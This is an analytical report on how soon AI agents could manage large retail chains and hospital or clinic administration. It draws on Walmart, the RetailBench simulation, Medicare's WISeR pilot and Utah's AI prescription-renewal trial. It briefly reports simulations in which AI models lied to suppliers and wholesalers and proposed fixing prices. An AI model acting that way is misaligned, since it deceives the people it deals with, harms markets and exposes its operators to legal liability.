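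In the shops, software helps with planning, and people deal with whatever goes wrong. Walmart's AI tools for shop staff reach 1.5 million workers. The company said in 2025 that one of them had cut the time team leaders need to plan shifts from 90 minutes to 30. People still hire and dismiss staff, calm angry customers and notice when a freezer sounds wrong. About three quarters of Walmart's salaried managers in American shops, clubs and distribution began in hourly jobs, and they probably learned much of what they know by doing the work. An AI agent would have to learn it from records and the staff.

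Executives set strategy, which is the hardest layer to test. During the last financial year, Walmart began merging Sam's Club's supply chain with that of its main American business. A merger like this gives executives only one result to learn from, whereas restocking gives a manager thousands a day. It may take years to find out whether the merger was wise, and nobody will ever see what would have happened without it.

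### What the companies say about jobs

Furner told Fortune (2026) in September 2025 that he expected the company to have roughly as many people in "two years, three years, five years" as it had then. That period covers Petersson's date of June 2028. Doug McMillon, then chief executive, said that some jobs would disappear and others would replace them, according to Fortune (2025). One new job is "agent builder", an employee who makes AI tools for the merchants. The company also expected to keep people, not humanoid robots, in roles that deal directly with customers.

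Walmart repeated the message within a week of Petersson's talk, when it gathered thousands of employees at its headquarters and told them that AI would enhance their jobs, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Tries to Assuage AI Worries as Tech-Related Layoffs Rise* (2026). In July its head of personnel, Donna Morris, was more cautious, writing in a report by Walmart (2026) that "it seems too early to make predictions on the impact". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was blunter, telling employees in June 2025 that he expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years.

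Walmart has an interest in reassuring its 2.1 million employees, so these statements are weak evidence of what it will do. Walmart could also replace many managers with AI without contradicting them. If software replaced half of the 128,000 salaried employees in the United States, Walmart's total workforce would fall by 3 per cent, and Furner could still say that it had roughly the same number of people.

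### When managers overrule the software

Chains that use software to recommend decisions usually let managers override them, and several have measured the results of those overrides. These measurements are the best available evidence on whether human managers improve routine decisions.

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran the best-known experiment on human overrides at a retailer of replacement car parts. Merchants there could override a program that made decisions from sales data, since they might know things that the data did not contain. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), they found that the overrides reduced profitability by almost 6 per cent on average. The merchants did better than the program on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products.

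This is probably because a program has plenty of data on an old product and little on a new one. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports results consistent with this from a large retailer. Managers there improved forecasts when they overrode the model selectively, where there was little past data or conditions were very uncertain. They made forecasts worse when they gave in to pressure from others in the company or had incentives of their own.

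A Chinese company with more than 59,000 smart vending machines tested whether limiting workers' changes to its software's recommendations could reduce stock without hurting sales. It randomly assigned 553 workers to three groups. The first could not change the recommendations, the second could change them freely, and the third could reduce the recommended quantity for at most two products per machine. Free changes lowered stock by 1.95 per cent but also lowered sales by 1.19 per cent. With the limit, stock fell by 1.28 per cent and sales did not suffer. The workers did have useful knowledge, and the limit protected sales by making them choose more carefully which products to change.

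Overriding an automatic order can be sensible, even for familiar goods. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, a study of 19,417 combinations of item and shop at a supermarket chain, found that store managers consistently moved automatic orders from busy days to quieter ones. The system minimised the cost of holding stock, but the managers also considered the work of unpacking it, which their own staff had to do. Judged only by the cost of holding stock, their sensible changes would have looked like mistakes.

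Store managers order more fresh food than the software advises because they fear empty shelves, and some of it spoils, according to The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle*. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a pharmacy chain that let its local managers set prices. The managers did not use this power for two months, and then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive.

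Software can also help without taking over. *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) studied a chain that gave an ordering program to only some of its shops. In those shops, service levels, a measure of how reliably a shop has what customers want, rose by 2.9 per cent with no extra stock, and managers spent less time on orders each day.

For routine stock decisions, doing "at least as well as its human managers" is not a very high standard, and software met it years ago. But that software relies on forecasts and formulas, and people still make better decisions about new products, unusual events and costs that nobody has entered in the system. An AI agent would have to take over those decisions too. Unlike a formula, a language model can read a supplier's email or a news story about a heatwave, so it has some chance of making them well, but none of these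 trials tested one.

### RetailBench, a simulated supermarket

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a simulation of a single supermarket. The agent starts with 30,000 in cash and pays 600 a day in rent for 180 days. It chooses from 96 products in 20 categories, can shelve 40 at a time, and can store 15,000 units. Each product has five suppliers, who differ in price, quality and delivery time. Food spoils, customers return bad goods and leave reviews, and news stories raise or lower demand or costs.

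The products, prices and customer numbers come from the records of Dominick's, a former supermarket chain in Chicago, and the reviews come from Amazon. Zhang and colleagues describe the task as a partially observable decision process, meaning that the agent has to act without seeing everything that determines the outcome. It can look up sales, stock and suppliers' quotes, but has to infer a supplier's quality from returns and reviews.

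Zhang and colleagues compared seven models with a set of rules that they wrote by hand. They call these rules an oracle, because the rules can use data inside the simulator that the agents cannot see. The oracle is therefore a mark to aim at, whereas the formulas in AutoVend were a fair rival. Final net worth is cash plus the value of goods in stock and on order:

| Manager | Days in business | Final net worth | Units sold |
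|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle rules | 180 | 131,510 | 267,998 |
| GPT-5.5 | 180 | 24,351 | 136,405 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 180 | 10,121 | 164,417 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 130 | 792 | 86,214 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73 | –398 | 23,521 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71 | 1,183 | 35,622 |
| GLM-5.1 | 60 | –2,134 | 7,016 |
| Grok-4.3 | 58 | 828 | 11,305 |

No model made a profit. The bottom four did very badly, since a manager who bought and sold nothing could have paid the rent for 50 days. The figures overstate how well most of the models did, because Zhang and colleagues ran them under up to three set-ups and reported only the best run of each.

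GPT-5.5, the best agent, did better than its loss of 5,649 suggests, because that figure is after paying 108,000 in fixed rent over the 180 days. Before rent, it made about 102,000 from trading. The oracle, a set of rules with inside information, made about 210,000 before rent, roughly twice as much.

GPT-5.5 consulted every kind of evidence that Zhang and colleagues considered critical before 97 per cent of its orders and price changes, but it used the evidence poorly. Its prices were on average 18 per cent away from the estimated best price, compared with 2 per cent for the oracle. The models as a group chose the cheapest supplier 56 per cent of the time and the best one 21.5 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from picking one of the five suppliers at random. Customers returned 6.5 per cent of what GPT-5.5 sold and 2 per cent of what the oracle sold.

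The agents also neglected most of the shop's products. The oracle dealt with 38 products a day. DeepSeek-V4-Pro dealt with more than any other model, but still fewer than eight, and it missed a third of the products that were selling fastest or had run out. This is far short of what managing 150,000 products would require.

Part of that failure comes from the tools. The agents could write programs to analyse the whole shop at once, but those programs could not place orders or change prices, so the agents had to make each change in a separate step. A real chain would connect its agent to a system that orders ordinary products automatically, and the agent would set the policy and look into the exceptions. But better tools would not have corrected the decision to choose the cheapest supplier despite frequent returns.

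As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, RetailBench leaves out staff, competitors, promotions and additional shops, so it covers perhaps three of the seven kinds of decision a chain has to make. Its results are also a weak guide to the newest models, because OpenAI has released several since GPT-5.5, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which beat the formulas in AutoVend. A current model might well make a profit in this supermarket, but it would still have to close most of a twofold gap to match the oracle.

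### Cameras and robots in the shops

Even with people doing the physical work, an AI manager needs to know what is on the shelves. Stock records are often wrong because customers put things back in the wrong place, shoplifters steal merchandise, and boxes get lost in the back room.

Walmart once used robots to look for gaps on its shelves. Machines from Bossa Nova Robotics rolled along the aisles of about 500 shops and photographed the shelves. Walmart gave them up in 2020. Staff who were already walking the aisles to collect online orders could report the gaps about as well. The decision shows that the robots were not worth the money, but not that they failed at the task. An AI manager could get the same reports from the same staff.

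Amazon tried to do without tills in its Go shops, which opened to the public in 2018. Cameras and shelf sensors recorded what customers picked up, and customers walked out without stopping to pay. In 2024 Amazon removed the system from its larger Fresh supermarkets in the United States. Press reports said that workers in India had been checking about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon disputed this and said that the workers mainly labelled data to improve the system. If the reports were even roughly right, shops that looked automatic to customers relied on a great deal of human checking.

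The same doubt applies to the most ambitious recent demonstration, Agibot's 24-hour convenience store test of November 2026. Agibot livestreamed the test, which ran through the lunch and evening rushes and overnight. The robots' tasks included greeting customers and serving hot food. Before the test ended, Vending Times relayed a warning that viewers could not tell from the stream whether each robot worked without human help.

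Anthropic has published clearer results on a smaller task. In August 2025 two teams of its employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. In 2026 Ilie, Freeman and Troy repeated most of the steps with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the commands (*Project Fetch*, 2026). The four steps that both human teams had completed, such as connecting to the robot's camera and laser sensor, took the team without Claude 361 minutes, the team with Claude 181 minutes, and the model less than ten minutes.

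Claude then failed to fetch the ball. It could walk the robot behind the ball and line it up, but it could not control the push. The human teams had not managed to program this either, although after some practice they could do it by hand with a controller. A more experienced researcher wrote a program that worked, and Ilie and colleagues think current models probably could too, given more time and better supporting software.

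This suggests that AI may soon make robots much cheaper for shops to install, but that handling a bruised peach or a torn bag of flour will remain difficult for them. That difficulty would delay a Walmart with no shop workers, but it matters less to an estimate of when AI could do the managers' jobs.

### Where the law requires a person

Walmart needs no special permission to let software make most buying, pricing and logistics decisions, such as how many tins of soup to order. Restrictions apply to particular parts of the business.

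The strictest licensing rules apply to the pharmacy. American states license each pharmacy and generally require a named pharmacist to take charge of it, who can lose their own licence if something goes wrong. The rules for alcohol are similar but looser. Each shop needs a licence, many states check the people behind it, and staff must refuse customers who are too young. Walmart already employs the pharmacists and licensed managers, and an AI that planned their budgets and stock would not replace them. But they would need to be free to refuse its instructions.

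Other rules limit what a manager may decide without saying who must decide it. Oregon makes large retailers give staff their rotas 14 days in advance and pay extra for late changes, and New York City and Los Angeles have similar rules. Many states penalise shops that charge more at the till than the shelf price, and New York requires a notice when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. Software is well suited to following such rules if somebody has entered them. If nobody has, it can fail as Luna did when it lost its staff rota the day after Andon Market opened. In a chain of 4,611 shops, software that misread one rule could break it across a whole state by the next morning.

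Politicians can also object to legal practices. The Senate Banking Committee (2024) wrote to Walmart, concerned that the company was beginning to use dynamic pricing in its shops. Furner's promise of September 2026 shows that such pressure works. No law required him to make it, and it now limits what any AI at Walmart may do with prices.

Walmart is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware requires company directors to be human. Federal law requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its accounts personally, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A Walmart with "no humans" in it, as Petersson describes future rivals, would be illegal in 2028 unless Delaware and Congress both changed the law.

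### Is large retail "two years" away?

One argument that AI could do the job by June 2028 is that software already does much of it. Walmart has programs that forecast demand for 150 million combinations of item and shop, so an agent would not have to learn to do this. It would have to supervise those programs, handle the exceptions, deal with suppliers and explain its decisions to executives. Walmart also has the engineers and data to build a far better system than Andon Labs has given Luna. The models are improving quickly too. In early 2025 they could not reliably run one simulated vending machine, but by late 2026 one had beaten a set of formulas at running twenty.

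However, no agent has yet run a real shop at a profit, and in the supermarket simulation the agents judged suppliers poorly as well as having poor tools. In other simulations, models have lied to wholesalers and proposed fixing prices, which would be ruinous for a company that buys from thousands of suppliers and has regulators watching it. Agents' ability to manage people is largely untested. In the one dismissal at Andon Market, a human had to notice the problem first.

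June 2028 is therefore a reasonable guess for when an agent could handle pricing, restocking, logistics and much of the buying at least as well as the people who do it now, with conventional software doing the calculations. That date seems too early for an agent to run individual shops or set strategy, unless AI has become generally more capable than people by then. Petersson thinks this may happen, but in that case his estimate for Walmart follows from his general forecast, and we learn little about retail from it.

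A chain could test AI management much more reliably than Andon Labs can. Walmart could let an agent make the decisions for 50 shops and compare the results with those of 50 similar shops under human managers, much as the convenience store chain did with its ordering program. According to the annual report, sales peak in the last quarter of the financial year, from November to January, so a proper test should include a Christmas. Only one full Christmas season remains before June 2028, so a chain that wanted an answer by then would have to start by the autumn of 2027.

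The law already permits AI to do most of the work of running a chain like Walmart. The company is already allowed to let an agent choose its soup suppliers and set its prices, within the ordinary law. Two years from now, in 2028, pharmacists, licence holders, directors and the two officers who sign the accounts will almost certainly still have to be human. These requirements don't prevent an AI from making nearly all the other decisions.

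Two years is least believable as an estimate of when large chains will adopt AI managers. Walmart has said that people will oversee its prices, its plan for Wally leaves strategy to the merchants, and Danker told investors that he finds growth a more interesting use of AI than efficiency. Walmart makes $2 billion in sales a day, so it has a lot to lose from experimenting with its management, and its competitors are not yet forcing it to. For a substantial share of large chains to have AI managers by June 2028, several would need to begin now, and none has announced that it has.

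The best argument for an early date is that adoption might happen without an announcement. Wally could start by placing small orders within limits a merchant sets. If those went well, the merchant would probably raise the limits, and after a year or two might be approving hundreds of decisions a day without reading them. Walmart would still have its merchants, and Furner's forecast about headcount would still hold. An outsider would need to know how often the merchants rejected the AI's decisions to tell whether it was running the business, and retailers do not publish that figure.

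## Health care: running a hospital or clinic

Hospitals and insurers already use software to draw up nurse rosters, match patients to beds and review requests for treatment. Petersson's "maybe five years", or about June 2031, is a reasonable estimate of when AI could take over most of this office work. That is too early for AI to run a whole hospital, because a staffing decision can lead to a patient's death and American law reserves several management decisions for named or licensed people.

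### Which part of health care?

In the remarks Lichtenberg quotes, Petersson does not specify which kind of health care business he had in mind. An insurer decides which treatments to pay for. A billing office turns doctors' notes into claims, and most of its mistakes can be corrected by repaying money. A clinic with three doctors has appointments, a lease and a few staff, so managing it is a bit like managing a shop. A nursing home cares for frail residents day and night. A hospital does some of each of these things and also runs operating theatres, laboratories and an emergency department.

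An AI could manage any of these businesses while doctors and nurses treated the patients, just as Mona manages a café without making the coffee. AI systems that make medical decisions without a doctor need separate evidence and legal approval. But the two kinds of work overlap, because managers decide how many nurses work on a ward, and that decision can affect whether patients survive.

### Rosters, beds and operating theatres

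*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six months of manual rosters with six months of AI-assisted ones for 156 nurses at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. One program predicts how much work each nurse can take on. Another searches for a roster that shares out nights and weekends fairly and obeys fixed rules, such as minimum staffing and at least 11 hours' rest between shifts. The average time spent making rosters fell from 32 hours a month to six, and the error rate fell from 18.3 to 4.8 per cent. In an emergency, the system could rearrange the shifts within eight minutes.

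The program guarantees that its rosters break none of the fixed rules, yet the hospital recorded an average of 1.3 violations per roster. People probably changed the rosters afterwards, when somebody fell ill or swapped a shift. One table is also hard to believe, because it shows the least experienced nurses working exactly 69 night shifts, 69 weekend shifts, 69 overtime shifts and 69 runs of consecutive nights before the change, and 49 of each after it. Shia and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure what happened to patients, so the time saved is the most useful result.

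There is still little research on such systems. *Digital Innovations in Nursing Workforce Management*, a September 2026 review, covers only 14 primary studies, most about forecasting demand or optimising shifts. The nurses and nurse leaders in *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling* liked the idea of a neutral planner but wanted a person to keep final responsibility.

Assigning beds is partly a sorting problem, and conventional software can do much of it. *Patterns in Duration of Emergency Department Boarding and Variation by Sociodemographic Factors* describes a hospital with about 1,000 beds where an algorithm guides bed assignment. The algorithm prioritizes patients who have waited longest and matches them to beds by level of care, gender, infection risk and similar criteria.

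Machine learning could help hospitals start looking for beds sooner. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses at six New York hospitals to predict whether each emergency patient would need admission. Over 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6 per cent of the time and a model was right 85.4 per cent of the time. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because only about a fifth of the patients needed admission, and always predicting "no" would have been right about 80 per cent of the time. The model correctly predicted 71 per cent of the admissions and the nurses 65 per cent, which is a more informative comparison. However, about four in ten of the patients the model expected to stay went home, so a hospital that reserved a bed for every predicted admission would leave many beds empty while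 other patients waited.

Changing how people work may help more than making better predictions. *Reducing Emergency Department (ED) Boarding Time Through Lean Redesign* describes a hospital that removed a two-hour wait from its admission process, assigned beds earlier and gave nurses clearer responsibilities. The time patients spent with nothing useful happening fell from 290 to 90 minutes, without any AI. An AI manager could propose such a redesign, but it would also have to persuade several departments to change their habits.

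Scheduling operating theatres is a similar planning problem. *Using Machine Learning to Predict-Then-Optimize Elective Orthopedic Surgery Scheduling* describes models trained on data from about half a million patients to predict how long knee and hip replacements take. A second program used the predictions to schedule operations on simulated days based on a Canadian hospital. For knee replacements, 78 per cent of predictions were within 30 minutes of the actual time, so about one operation in five would still disrupt the schedule.

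### Purchasing and billing

Buying gloves and saline for a hospital is much like restocking a supermarket, except when supplies run short. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded a Baxter factory in North Carolina that made about 60 per cent of America's intravenous fluids. Many hospitals postponed operations to save what they had, and deciding which operations could wait took medical judgement.

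Billing suits AI better, because the work is mostly text and a person can check a claim later. The main danger is dishonesty. A hospital can often earn more if its claims make patients look sicker than they are. In Andon Labs' simulations, several models lied to suppliers when the goal was a large bank balance. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly or recklessly sends the federal government false bills can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each bill.

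### Medicare's test of AI in insurance approvals

The most informative official evidence comes from insurance approvals. In January 2026 Medicare, the American government's insurance scheme for older people, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors there need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures to be sure that Medicare will pay. Six private companies review the requests and may use AI, but a human clinician must review every refusal. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, plans to continue the pilot until the end of 2031.

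In Texas, about 62 per cent of requests were approved at first, and 84 per cent after physicians reviewed the rest, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. The physicians reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals, or nearly 60 per cent. Some reversals may have happened because missing paperwork arrived, so they were not necessarily software errors. But the figure is close to a measure of how often humans intervene, which neither Andon Labs nor Walmart has published. In June the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) wrote to CMS asking for approval, refusal and appeal figures from every state in the pilot.

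The companies earn more when Medicare pays for less. EFF, a digital-rights group, sued the government and obtained about 1,000 pages of records. The records show that two of the companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. CMS does not pay for refusals that patients successfully appeal, but poor quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. A human reviewer paid on the same terms would have the same incentive to refuse, so the refusals alone are poor evidence about AI.

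Some of the worst delays came from ordinary administration. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. The company in Ohio told CMS it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. In April, hospitals in Washington state reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two.

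The pilot has already changed what patients receive. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study that compared health records from the six pilot states with records from elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states received steroid injections for back pain 15 per cent less often than expected, and the other targeted treatments nearly 20 per cent less often. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Paperwork may explain more of the drop than AI does, because doctors may stop requesting a treatment if the request takes too much effort. The difference between the pilot states and the others shrank after the first three months.

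WISeR shows that a government may permit AI to do a job before the companies involved can do it reliably. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the document launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. Politicians can also withdraw that permission. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. Private insurers face similar pressure. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) describes class actions and congressional investigations over AI-assisted refusals.

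### Decisions that the law gives to people

American law can restrict an AI manager in three ways, and hospitals face all of them. It can reserve a job for a person, require a person to make a particular decision, or make somebody liable for whatever the AI does.

To receive Medicare payments, a hospital must meet conditions set out in the eCFR, the federal government's online rulebook. *42 CFR § 482.12* (2021) requires the hospital's governing body to appoint a chief executive "who is responsible for managing the hospital". The rule does not mention AI, but software has no legal personality and cannot take on legal responsibility, so the chief executive has to be human. The rule does not require the chief executive to hold a licence or specify how many decisions they must make personally. For small rural emergency hospitals, the eCFR's *Condition of participation* (2026) allows a single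 "responsible individual" to take the place of a governing body.

The rules are stricter for work closer to the patient. The Code of Federal Regulations' *42 CFR § 482.12* (2015) requires every Medicare patient to be under the care of a doctor or another listed practitioner. The nursing section of the code's *Conditions of Participation for Hospitals* (2014) matters more to a manager because it makes a registered nurse responsible for running the nursing service, including deciding how many nurses and other staff each area needs. A registered nurse must also assign each patient's nursing care.

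Nursing homes have the clearest restriction on who may manage them. Federal law requires states to license nursing home administrators, and the licence belongs to an individual.

The rules for clinics depend on the state. Many states limit the power of companies and other unlicensed owners over medical practices, because an owner interested in profit might interfere with treatment. The Medical Board of California lists business decisions that a licensed physician should make, including the choice of medical equipment, the terms of contracts with insurers, billing procedures and the number of patients a doctor must see. Florida has looser ownership rules, but a clinic owned by outside investors generally needs a medical director.

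California also restricts insurers. SB 1120, a 2024 law, requires a licensed physician or another competent clinician to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, according to the bill author's California State Senate page. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) explains that the standards also cover contractors, so an insurer cannot avoid them by hiring a software company.

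| Post or decision | How the rule binds an AI manager | What the AI could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital chief executive | Reserves the post for a person | Make most business decisions under that person's authority |
| Nurse numbers in a hospital | Requires a registered nurse's decision | Propose staffing levels and rosters |
| Nursing home administrator | Reserves the post for a licensed person | Prepare the administrator's decisions |
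| Listed business decisions in a California medical practice | Requires a physician's decision | Manage the diary and draft contracts |
| Refusals by a California insurer | Requires a clinician's decision | Approve requests alone |
| Bills to the federal government | Makes the business liable | Prepare and send the bills |

In England, companies without medical owners can run general practices under some National Health Service (NHS) contracts, which many American states would not allow. But private hospitals, clinics and care homes generally need a registered manager, a named person whom the Care Quality Commission vets. NHS hospital trusts do not need one, although their boards must include a doctor or dentist and a nurse or midwife. An AI running a small private clinic could therefore face a stricter rule in London than in Miami.

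As with Walmart's price changes, human approval may mean little in practice. A director of nursing who spends five minutes approving an AI's staffing plan for 40 wards probably satisfies the wording of the federal rule, even though the director has hardly made the decision.

### A nurse calls in sick

Suppose a ward has 25 patients and five registered nurses for the night. An hour before the shift, one of them calls in sick. If nobody replaces her, the other four will each have about six patients instead of five.

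In *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, Saville, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied 626,313 patients at four NHS trusts and found that each day of below-average nurse staffing early in a patient's stay was associated with an 8 per cent higher risk of death. For a patient with a 4 per cent chance of dying within 30 days, one such day raises the risk to about 4.3 per cent. Among 25 newly admitted patients, that is roughly one extra death for every 13 such days.

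This calculation assumes that the staffing caused the deaths, which an observational study cannot prove. It probably also overstates the effect of one absence, because the patients who avoided short-staffed days had nursing well above the ward's average. Even if the true effect were a tenth as large, a hospital with 40 wards would have to take it seriously. By contrast, Andon Market lost a few sales at most when an employee opened the shop 68 minutes late.

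The manager has several options, and each has a drawback:

- **Leave the gap.** This is the cheapest choice. In California it would also be illegal, because the state allows at most five patients per nurse on an ordinary medical ward. England has no such limit.
- **Hire an agency nurse.** Saville and colleagues estimate that filling gaps with agency staff saves 62 per cent fewer lives than filling them with permanent staff.
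- **Ask a day nurse to stay on.** She knows the patients, but she is tired. *Nurse Staffing Configurations and Nurse Absence Due to Sickness* reports that nurses who worked more long shifts were more likely to be off sick afterwards, so the manager may face the same problem next week.
- **Borrow a nurse from another ward.** The other ward is then a nurse short.
- **Stop admitting patients to the ward.** New patients then wait in the emergency department. Nover and colleagues cite research in which 17.4 per cent of intensive care patients died after a delayed admission, compared with 12.9 per cent of those admitted promptly.

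A rostering program like the one in Taiwan could find an available nurse within minutes, but it could choose between paying an agency fee and accepting a small chance of a death only if someone had specified how to weigh them. Human managers make the same trade-off, usually without putting a number on it.

The best choice may also depend on facts that are not in any record. Perhaps one patient has become confused since the afternoon and keeps trying to climb out of bed, or the only nurse available to borrow has never worked with heart patients. The ward's senior nurse knows this because she has just walked past the beds. An AI manager would have to interrupt her work to ask. If it relied on the roster alone, it could choose the wrong nurse, and the ward would still look fully staffed.

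### Is health care "five years" away?

June 2031 is a reasonable guess for when AI will be able to handle just the administration of a hospital or clinic. Conventional software can already do many of the calculations for rosters, beds and stock, and language models can read the letters and notes that conventional software can't. Reliability is the bigger obstacle. The systems in Taiwan and New York each did one narrow job, and in Texas, physicians reversed most of the initial refusals. An AI manager would have to do several such jobs at once and notice when they conflicted.

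The law already permits AI to do much of this work. The owner of a billing office could hand its management to an AI now and accept the liability. Insurers can automate approvals even where a clinician has to make the refusals. They can also use the same software across millions of customers, so AI could be doing most of their approval work before 2031. AI would take longer to start running a small clinic in California than in Florida, and a nursing home will need a licensed administrator until legislators change the law.

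Showing that an AI could run a whole hospital safely would be much harder. Shadow operation would reveal where its decisions differed from those of human managers, but not how many patients would have died under each. To detect a rise in the death rate from 4 to 4.3 per cent by the usual statistical standards (80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level), a trial would need about 70,000 patients under AI managers and as many under human ones. Three hospitals with 1,000 beds each would take about a year to admit all 140,000. But the trial would need many more hospitals, because patients in the same hospital share the same managers, so their results are not independent. Hospitals would also want smaller trials first, so the main trial would probably have to start by 2029 to produce a result by June 2031.

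CMS could relax its hospital rules within a few years, but it would have little reason to before such a trial. The most that seems likely by June 2031 is a hospital where AI makes most of the purchasing, billing and scheduling decisions, while a human chief executive is accountable for them and a nurse can overrule the staffing plan. If Petersson meant a hospital with no human decision-makers, five years is too short.

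## AI systems that make medical decisions without a doctor

Utah is letting an AI system renew prescriptions to test whether AI can take over a small part of doctors' medical work, not just administration. The state set aside its licensing rules for the trial fairly quickly, but doctors were still checking every renewal seven months after the launch.

### The waiver

American law generally lets only licensed professionals authorise prescriptions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the trade agrees. In October 2025 the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a start-up that runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. The service went live in January 2026.

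The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's signed *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to authorise prescription renewals for Utah residents. The division promises not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice. It also promises not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided they have no direct contact with the patient. A licensed person's name therefore stays on the prescription, as the law requires in pharmacies and nursing homes, but the agreement removes most of the threat that this person will lose their licence.

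To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks the details against a national database of dispensed prescriptions. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses, and the system either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a doctor.

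The original list had 192 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and vitamin E. It left out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). But in the same memo, the office proposed requiring recent laboratory results for three drugs on the list, the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, records that one drug has since been removed, presumably flecainide.

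Under the agreement, doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

### Who pays for a mistake

The agreement does not limit an injured patient's right to sue, and Doctronic must cover any losses the trial causes the two state agencies. Politico reported at the launch that the company had also bought malpractice insurance covering the AI.

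Doctronic's terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Liability insurance pays when the insured company is liable, so it would have been little help to a patient whose claim these terms blocked. In May 2026 the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the trial. The state's slides list clearer liability terms among the later improvements.

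### What the reviewing doctors found

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results Utah has published from the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors accepted about 66 of the 72 and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other six or so. They considered about nine of the 28 referrals overcautious.

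A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That figure overstates the system's performance, because the second doctor saw only the disputed cases and so could only raise the approval rate. A fairer test would have included some of the renewals that the first doctor had accepted.

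The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a fainting spell, the reviewers might not have known about it. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

About three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risks at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses.

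The trial is too small to rule out rare harms. If none of 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 80, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If none of 1,250 patients did, the limit would be about one in 400, and a service with a million patients could still seriously harm about 2,400 of them. The planned phases can therefore show that the AI usually makes the decision a doctor would, but not that it is safe enough to use without a doctor across a whole country.

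### Objections from doctors and patient groups

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial. They had learned of it only after the service went live, and they argued that every refill is a chance to adjust doses and check for side effects. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. This was a good answer for the first phase, but the board was also worried about what would happen when the reviews stopped. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

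The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, opposes autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe. It points out that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not prove safety, since both can miss the same problem. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board's call for suspension and warned that busy doctors could approve whatever the AI recommends without checking it.

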